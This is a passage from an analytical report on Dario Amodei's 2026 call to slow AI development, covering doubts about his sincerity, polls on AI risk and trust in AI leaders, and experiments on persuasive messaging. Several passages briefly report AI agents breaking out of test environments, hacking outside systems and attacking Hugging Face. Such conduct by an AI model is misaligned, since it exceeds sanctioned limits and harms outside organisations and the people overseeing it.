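| Outside evaluators | Some loss of secrecy | What the evaluators publish |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. But he acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up some of the lost time.

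Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case for doubt. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, so only the company can confirm the delay. Anthropic also kept releasing the models it earns money from. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November. The company had also already mentioned the delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, listing the decision among the risks to investors.

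That last fact makes the November announcement look like a second use of old news. But a false statement in a prospectus can bring a lawsuit, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. The company also told investors in writing that safety measures might reduce its revenue and help competitors gain ground. Basu reported that a leaked version of the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every danger they can think of in such documents to protect themselves, so the phrase doesn't indicate how likely those risks are, but it does show that Anthropic wasn't reserving its alarm for the public.

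The share price is a poor guide to the cost of the delay. The stock rose by 7 or 8% on the morning of the essay, after dipping below its offer price of $83 the week before. Tech Trenches took the rise as a sign that investors did not see six weeks as a cost. But investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay, so the price should have reflected its cost before the essay appeared. Funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day, which could have raised the price. And an investor might welcome a delay that makes a disastrous accident or a theft less likely.

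The larger weakness in the signal is that Anthropic delayed partly to protect the new model's weights from theft. The weights, the numbers that make the model work, are among the most valuable things Anthropic owns, and a leader with no fear of extinction would want to protect them too. OpenAI's behaviour raises a similar doubt, because a company loses less ground by delaying when its main rival is also delaying. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

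Suppose a listener starts out 50% confident that Amodei is sincere. If sincere leaders are six times as likely as insincere ones to make such a delay, it would raise that confidence to 86%. If they are only one and a half times as likely, it would raise it to 60%. The lower figure seems closer, because the delay's purpose also serves the business, nobody can check the dates, and the products still arrived. The reassignment of engineers is somewhat stronger evidence, because moving more than 100 people away from improving models is a continuing expense. Evaluators inside the company could strengthen all of this evidence with little effort by confirming when training was due to start and when it did.

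### Reading the episode

This time Amodei's request was about as strong as his warning. He feared that AI was improving too fast for people to control, and he asked for a law to slow it. Some critics still said he asked for too little, but they were now mainly people who wanted a halt or doubted that his rules would have much effect. Others asked who would control the slowdown and who would profit from it. Le Pogam, Karpf and the Global Times agree on little else, but each objected to the power the plan would give someone.

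The bolder request did not win over people who doubted his motives, either. Sceptics who had read modest requests as advertising read this one as an attempt to form a cartel or promote the share offering, and its timing made that easy.

Sanders announced his bill, and Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down, before Amodei published his essay, so the essay cannot have prompted either. Both men were reacting at least partly to a real incident and to a resignation that more than 100 million people had seen. Amodei more plausibly spread the idea of embedded evaluators, which Altman adopted in direct reply and the White House accord included in a looser form.

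Trump's change of tone is harder to explain. It came after the break-outs at two companies and on either side of the November midterm elections. Axios observed that Americans had already been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. Any of these could have influenced Trump even without the essay.

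In January, Amodei had published an even darker essay but asked only for disclosure laws. Comparing the responses in January and September doesn't show how much the larger request mattered, because by September the models were stronger, one group of agents had attacked a real company, and Amodei's rivals had their own reasons to agree with him. His sincerity will face a harder test in January 2027, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to start training. Waiting longer would mean losing ground as a listed company, while shareholders watch Google's releases.

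## What opinion polls show

Most Americans think AI could be dangerous and want the government to restrain it, but they don't trust the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders. Since the same people answered both questions, at least 47% must share the lab leaders' fear while having little or no trust in them.

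### Belief in the risk

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those polled, 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. It is easy to be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen, so the 38% is probably a better measure of serious worry than the two concerned groups combined.

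Poll respondents worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found the same order. Lab leaders who warn about losing control of AI are therefore describing the danger that fewer people rank first.

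Politico's poll let respondents choose among several levels of risk. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, just after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

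People worry less about extinction from AI than about more familiar harms. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, but only 33% that it would cause human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Voters who believe in the danger also rarely make it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In that survey, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 2% were in both groups.

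One explanation is that people give a dramatic answer to a pollster without believing it very deeply. Another is that they believe it but see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the *Terminator* films when the Associated Press asked him about AI, and said, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it." In Kim Witte's account of fear, people who feel powerless against a danger tend to push it out of mind.

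### How the wording changes the answer

From 29 May to 1 June, The Economist and YouGov showed people five statements about AI without naming the speakers. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Of those polled, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Someone who compared the 22% with the 63% in Politico's September poll might conclude that fear had almost tripled over the summer.

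The two questions measure different things. Only someone who is nearly certain of disaster should agree with Yudkowsky's statement. A person who puts the chance at 30% should disagree with it, but could sensibly tell Politico that the risk is moderate or significant. The statement is also conditional, so someone who thinks nobody will ever build superintelligence could agree with it without being worried.

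The table puts the 2026 results in order of size.

| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| Economist/YouGov | May–June | If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone will die | 22% |
| The Argument (registered voters) | May–June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
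| Politico/Public First | September | At least a significant risk of AI destroying humanity | 37% |
| Politico/Public First | September | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September | At least somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% |

The share is higher when the answer requires less certainty or less alarm. The public could have given all of these answers without changing its views between May and October. Views may still have changed, because the differences in wording could hide a shift of several points. But both early polls used fairly strict wording and the loosest questions came in September, so nobody can separate the effect of the date from the effect of the question.

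An older Reuters/Ipsos poll also suggests that the high figures are not new. In May 2023, about two weeks before the lab leaders signed the statement on extinction, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) reported that only 22% disagreed, and found the result unsurprising because there had already been so many warnings, many from people building the technology.

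### Trust in the speakers

Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% some, 29% not so much, and 45% none.

Two other polls in 2026 asked about executives by name. In August, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Most respondents distrusted each of the nine executives listed. Alex Karp, who heads the data-analysis company Palantir, was distrusted by the largest share, 81%. About 76% distrusted Amodei, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*.

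In May, the consultancy Veleonis and the pollster co/efficient had surveyed 1,566 registered voters. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives net ratings, the share of people with a positive view of someone minus the share with a negative view. Four executives' scores are available from both polls:

| Executive | Distrusted by people aged 18–34 | Net rating among voters |
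|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | 65% | −3 |
| Sam Altman | 69% | −51 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 71% | −66 |
| Dario Amodei | 76% | −33 |

Amodei looks worse than Altman in the CNBC poll and much better in the other. Young and old people may disagree about them, but the difference could also come from how well known each man is. In the CNBC poll, 35% trusted Nadella and 65% did not, which leaves no separate group for people who had never heard of him. Respondents who don't recognise a name probably pick "don't trust". In the other poll, which uses net ratings, people with no opinion pull the score towards zero. Amodei is probably less well known than Altman, which would hurt him in the CNBC poll and help him in the other.

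The ratings don't follow tone in any obvious way. Nadella, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang have mostly downplayed the danger. Nadella did best in both polls, but voters rated Zuckerberg far below Amodei. About 70% of the young people distrusted Huang, roughly the same share as distrusted Altman and Elon Musk.

The companies' other products may matter more than their leaders' tone. Veleonis found that voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by an average of 20 points, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all had negative ratings. Microsoft's decades of office software may explain Nadella's score. Veleonis sells advice on public opinion, so it has an interest in telling companies they have a trust problem, but the other polls also found one.

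Distrust also extends beyond AI executives. Gallup (2026) reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. That question covers every business that uses AI, not just the labs. A February survey by the Pew Research Center found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*.

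Amodei responded to such findings in August by calling the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that the causes go back decades. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports that he doubted any publicity campaign would help but thought actually curing cancer might. The Pew and Gallup results partly support his explanation. But it also suits him, because it implies that the AI labs did little to earn the distrust.

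None of these polls measures whether people think the warnings are sincere. Believing that a warning is sincere is different from trusting the speaker to act responsibly, since a person could believe that Amodei is frightened and still think he is reckless to keep building. Jacob Coxon wrote something close to this when he left Anthropic.

Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) found that 56% of surveyed computer science professors at leading American research universities thought AI executives were "extremely" or "somewhat" disingenuous in their calls for regulation. The result is now old and doesn't measure the general public's views. It also concerns the executives' calls for regulation rather than their fears, and a professor could have doubted those calls while believing the fears were sincere.

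### Support for the proposals

Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not. Given four options for how fast American companies should develop AI, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, with the rest unsure or not answering. Asked which was more important for America, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

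The CBS/YouGov respondents also wanted AI development to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop completely. But most thought America had to develop AI faster than China. The two views don't necessarily contradict each other, and Amodei's September plan also combined them.

Support shrinks as proposals become more drastic. Safety standards had 86% support, but only 48% of Politico's respondents wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. The lab leaders' requests in the autumn of 2026 were therefore fairly safe to make in public. Amodei's January request to start with disclosure laws was probably milder than most people wanted. In a March poll of 1,397 adults by Quinnipiac University, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

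Wording affects these figures as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data about AI, reports that 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and more than a third were unsure. Quinnipiac's 86% is much higher, but its question was about one sensible-sounding rule that would not directly burden the respondent. The question in the *AI Index* asked people to predict what the federal government would do and then judge it.

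Distrust of AI companies may even increase public support for their leaders' proposals. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People were more inclined to support restrictions on AI if they saw more risk or trusted the government more, and less inclined if they trusted AI companies more. If that still holds, someone who thinks Altman is a liar is likely to support a law to restrain OpenAI, including one that Altman has asked for.

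### Did the September warnings change minds?

Lab leaders Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing AI development in September 2026, long after a majority of the public had favored a slower pace. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of the 1,001 people in a July 2023 YouGov poll preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that in 2025, 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs.

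Four polls in 2026 asked whether AI was advancing too fast:

| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | not reported | 2% |
| Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | published 8 October | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the October figures from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share who said "too fast" was almost the same in October, after the September warnings, as in February. YouGov's figure shifted more over three weeks in May, when the question wording changed slightly, than the overall share did between February and October.

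Even this comparison is imperfect, because Pew recorded 16% of its respondents as not sure, while almost everyone in the October poll picked one of the three answers. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% chose "too fast" in February and 65% did in October. The polls give no sign of a rise, and the apparent fall may not be real either, because some people who would have told Pew they weren't sure may have chosen "about right" in October.

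The national total may hide changes within the parties. In late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. Donald Trump made his "hoax" remark in between, and some Republicans may have followed him. Republicans also seem to have gone from the more worried party to the less worried one since 2023, when 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters saw AI as a threat to humanity. In October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The shift is plausible, but these figures don't prove it, because different pollsters asked all these questions in different words.

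Two pollsters repeated the same question, which is a better way to detect a change. Quinnipiac found that the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% by March, and was 53% in September.

Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. The increase is the best available sign that the warnings had an effect, but it may be due to chance.

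A poll of a different 1,277 people would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 1.4 percentage points for the 39%. If the August sample was the same size, its standard error was about 1.3 points. The standard error of the difference is √(1.4² + 1.3²), or about 1.9 points, so the three-point rise is about 1.6 standard errors. Statisticians usually want about two before they rule out chance. If opinion had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in eight.

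The August sample may have been larger than September's. Reuters' regular monthly poll is usually about the size of September's, and Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,271 people for it in May. But Ipsos interviewed 4,505 people for a Reuters poll from 29 July to 3 August. If the 36% comes from that poll, the rise is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. Rounding adds more doubt, because if the published figures are 36% and 39%, the unrounded rise could be anywhere from two to four points.

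Opinion of AI also worsened on other measures before September. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, as Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported in July. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) shows that the share who expect AI to do more to hurt society than to help it rose from 44% to 52% over the year.

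### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Legislators have more say over a policy proposal than the average voter, but pollsters survey them less often. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The results are old, but the second survey is useful because it ran in May and June 2023, around the time of Altman's first Senate testimony and the statement on extinction.

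Among the officials surveyed, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Over the same year, the share of officials who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, and the share who expected them to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

The rise in support for regulation is about six standard errors, too large to be explained by chance, but the lab leaders may have had little to do with it. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two survey waves, and Hatz and colleagues consider the release the most likely cause, though they acknowledge that they can't rule out others. The officials also worried mostly about problems other than catastrophic risk. Large majorities expected more surveillance and misinformation, and 80% wanted stricter rules on data privacy.

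Of the local officials surveyed, 52% did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. They might rely more on experts, including the heads of AI companies, or follow their party. However, local officials seldom write laws about frontier models, and members of Congress have staff and hearings to draw on.

### Cause and effect

The polls are consistent with several explanations of how tone affects public opinion. Gallup's results fit the idea that alarm spreads and damages trust. The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, when lab leaders were signing statements about extinction. It fell to 31% by 2025, after Altman and others softened their language, and rose to 39% in 2026, the year of Amodei's darkest essay. Trust in businesses improved and then slipped over the same period.

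Worry about jobs explains the same pattern at least as well. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs fell from 75% to 73% in 2025, then rose to 79% in 2026. Opinion soured most among people under 30, whose fears about jobs also grew the most. Local fights over data centres were spreading too. Almost any explanation will seem to fit, because there are so few yearly readings and so many things changed at once.

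A single poll can't show whether distrust of AI companies comes before or after fear of AI. A frightening speech by a chief executive might make people distrust him. People who already distrust technology companies, perhaps because of social media, might also be more willing to believe that their products are dangerous. Either would leave most people worried about AI and suspicious of the people building it.

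Asking people whether they have heard the warnings doesn't show whether the warnings worried them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. If these respondents turned out to be more worried than the rest, the news might have worried them, or they might have followed it because they were already worried.

Two of the unattributed statements in the Economist/YouGov poll came from chief executives. Of the respondents, 65% agreed with Sundar Pichai's statement that AI will open up new ways of doing things that people can't yet imagine, and 54% agreed with Altman's that it will change jobs as earlier technologies did. If YouGov had told a random half of its respondents who was speaking, the difference between the halves would have measured how much Altman's name raises or lowers agreement with his statement.

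## What experiments on AI messages show

An experiment can separate a message's effect from its readers' existing views because researchers assign messages to readers at random. No published experiment appears to have varied the tone of an AI executive's warning, the name attached to it or the size of its request. Researchers have instead tested headlines about extinction, competing proposals for regulation and emails to legislators. Campaigners have tested their own arguments, often without a comparison group.

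### Headlines about extinction

Critics of the lab leaders often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. If they are right, the warnings help AI companies whether or not the speakers are sincere. Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain.

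Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, so that the writing style would be the same across topics. One group read five headlines about existential threats, each with a short introductory text. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and how much they would matter.

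The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average answer, compared with reading nothing.

| Belief | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI is capable of existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI is capable of immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI is capable of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
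| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would matter | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects, so they also applied a stricter standard. The asterisks mark the results that met it.

The headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The best evidence that they distracted people from immediate harms is the 0.42 fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed the stricter standard. But the larger Study 3 did not reproduce that fall, and most other results suggest slightly more concern about immediate harms. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

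Because the control group read nothing, some of these effects may come simply from reading about AI. The experiment also can't show whether a dire tone works better or worse than a calm one, because Hoes and Gilardi deliberately kept the style the same. But on average, the alarming subject did not make readers dismiss the danger.

A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, points out that the result doesn't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A voter can worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings, and holding them on superintelligence leaves fewer for biased hiring software.

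### A book talk at Harvard

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. On 11 March 2026 he spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience of about 180 people, 89 of whom answered both before and after the event. People chose from seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median rose by one range, from 50% to 70%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

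Newcomers to the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The expert row rests on two people who changed their minds, so it hardly counts as evidence that experts resist the argument.

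Kestin and Soares calculated that the results were 3,734 times as likely if people tended to raise their estimates as they would be if upward and downward moves were equally common. That makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't show what caused the increase. Everyone who answered had attended the event, so there was no control group. Some may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped they would. The organisers could have dealt with this by drawing lots for seats and surveying winners and losers a week later.

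The audience was also unusually worried about AI before the talk. Its median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although the Harvard question probably raised answers by telling people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. In the same pre-talk survey, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

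The book's title is about as severe and certain as a warning can be, yet newcomers were still persuaded. But anyone who found the title ridiculous probably stayed at home, so the survey leaves out the people most likely to react badly to an alarming tone. Soares is also a critic of the AI companies and has no AI model to sell, so his success is weak evidence of how the same audience would have received Sam Altman.

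Other advocates have relied on weaker measures. In the pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. To be polite, people may overstate how much an article changed their minds, and they may not remember exactly what they thought before reading it.

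### What campaigners learned from testing messages

Convincing people that a danger exists is easier than getting them to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), published by the think tank CFG, reports a message test with 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper attributes the weak response to existential risk to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty imagining exponential growth, and the story's lack of connection to their own lives.

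This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi, who measured beliefs. A headline about extinction can make someone rate the risk higher without giving them a reason to call a legislator. Similarly, few of the polled voters who think extinction is likely treat AI as a top political issue.

A lab leader who talked about jobs to build public pressure for regulation could win support for the wrong law, because rules to protect workers do little to stop an AI system from escaping control. He might also damage his credibility if people later learned that he mainly feared something else.

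Public support for a proposal also depends on how campaigners describe it. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters for *The AI Safety Majority*. Support for oversight ranged from 78% under the most popular framing to 59% under the least popular, which was national-security testing of the most capable models. That framing is close to the voluntary review Donald Trump ordered in June 2026, so the proposal that was easiest to get adopted in Washington may not have been the one voters liked most.

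*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal attempts to block state AI laws. Respondents read quotations from public figures without being told who had said them. An optimistic passage by Altman about scientific progress won 38% agreement and 18% disagreement. Respondents split almost evenly, 32% to 31%, on the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation.

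Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment" drew the most agreement, at 60%. Senator Josh Hawley's much harsher claim that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" drew 44%. The Pope's gentler tone may not explain the gap, because hardly anyone is against moral discernment, while Hawley was making a disputed claim about who gains from AI. Like YouGov's poll of unattributed statements, the survey shows how people respond to Altman's words but not how his name affects their response.

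### A warning from Musk, Altman and Amodei

One test did use executives' warnings. In late July 2026 the research firm Engagious tested arguments for AI safety rules on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. Participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies building AI, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

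In a second round in August, Engagious removed the three names and described how OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect." Listeners who would have dismissed catastrophe as speculation now had a real case to think about.

Engagious's results may mean that an incident persuades people better than an executive does, which would fit what happened in Washington after Claude Mythos Preview. The test can't establish this, because the firm did not assign people to the two scripts at random and changed several things at once. The second script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The firm's summary doesn't give the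 number of participants or name a client, so readers can't judge how far the results generalise or whether whoever paid for the test wanted a particular answer.

Even if the incident caused the whole improvement, conservatives may have disregarded the executives' names rather than been put off by them. Testing a script with both the incident and the names would have helped to show which happened.

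Participants in the first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The measures proposed in the August script included government testing, mandatory incident reports, a kill switch and tighter export controls on chips.

Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they were more willing to accept these specific measures than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

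Engagious also tried an optimistic script, but participants did not believe many of its claims about longer lives, abundant food and economic growth. Chris Lehane of OpenAI had argued in the spring that companies should talk more about AI's benefits. Their reactions suggest that promises of benefits can sound as far-fetched as predictions of doom, though a better script might have been more convincing.

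### Whose proposal is it?

Many people distrust AI companies and might therefore reject any rule the companies write. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested a similar idea in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between invented options whose features vary at random. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. A proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Since the features varied independently, they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

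The proposal's aim mattered most, and people chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety than when it aimed at innovation. They also preferred proposals from governments to those from technology firms, but by only about 3 points. Participants picked whichever proposal appeared first 56% of the time, so its position on the screen mattered about four times as much as who would write it. Lundgren and Tallberg balanced the positions, so this did not distort their results.

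People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government authorship, but Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

The 3-point gap is much smaller than it would have been if people dismissed everything technology companies wrote, which is mildly encouraging for lab leaders with policy proposals. But "technology firms" is a vague label, and someone who doesn't mind firms in general may still object to Altman. The proposals also came without any warning. And firms that develop the rules are regulating themselves, whereas Amodei has asked Congress to regulate his company.

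Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. They did not vary how risky people thought AI was, so the result does not prove that lab leaders' warnings build support for regulation. Some participants may already have disliked both AI and innovation-friendly rules.

Toscano and Stone's survey included a related experiment about politicians. Each participant considered one candidate for Congress, whose party and position on AI were assigned at random. The candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state regulation of AI, or speed up permits for power stations that supply data centres. Candidates from both parties gained support by backing liability. The researchers advise caution about people's statements that they would switch their votes, but the random assignment allows a fair comparison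 of the positions. The result suggests that politicians risk little with voters by backing that kind of rule, whatever voters think of AI executives.

### Emails to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a large experiment that tested messages on legislators. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices.

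Each office received one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails gave only background about the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind came in two versions, one stressing economic and technological competition and the other stressing ethics. Schiff and Schiff tracked who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar that December.

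Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices responded to the control email (an invented figure), 64 would respond to the expert information and 67 to the story. The great majority would not respond in all three cases.

The difference between stories and facts was too small to show that stories work better. The researchers wrote in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) that the result still surprised them, because people who work on AI policy emphasize expertise so much. The ethical version did as well as the economic one, and the legislator's party made no difference.

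This means a lab leader can use a vivid example without necessarily losing a legislator's attention. The result may not extend to vivid descriptions of catastrophe, because a wrongful arrest has already happened to a named person, while human extinction is hypothetical. The sender was also a non-partisan think tank with no AI products to sell.

Politics may have changed the result since then. Early American AI policy looked bipartisan, and Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* later examined whether it would stay that way. After David Sacks publicly attacked Anthropic in 2025, Republican and Democratic offices might respond very differently to the same email from that company.

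Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff noted that the legislatures that most need outside information may therefore be the least able to use it.

### Briefings in Westminster

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, tried meetings instead of emails. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Politicians attended all but 14 of them, and the rest were with staff only.

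After explaining the danger, ControlAI asked each politician to support a short statement. The statement first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the government should keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI.

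In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recounts that more than 100 politicians signed a ControlAI statement containing the word "extinction", though several staffers and members of Parliament had warned that nobody would. She found the first ten or so signatures the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and politicians became more willing to sign once people they trusted had.

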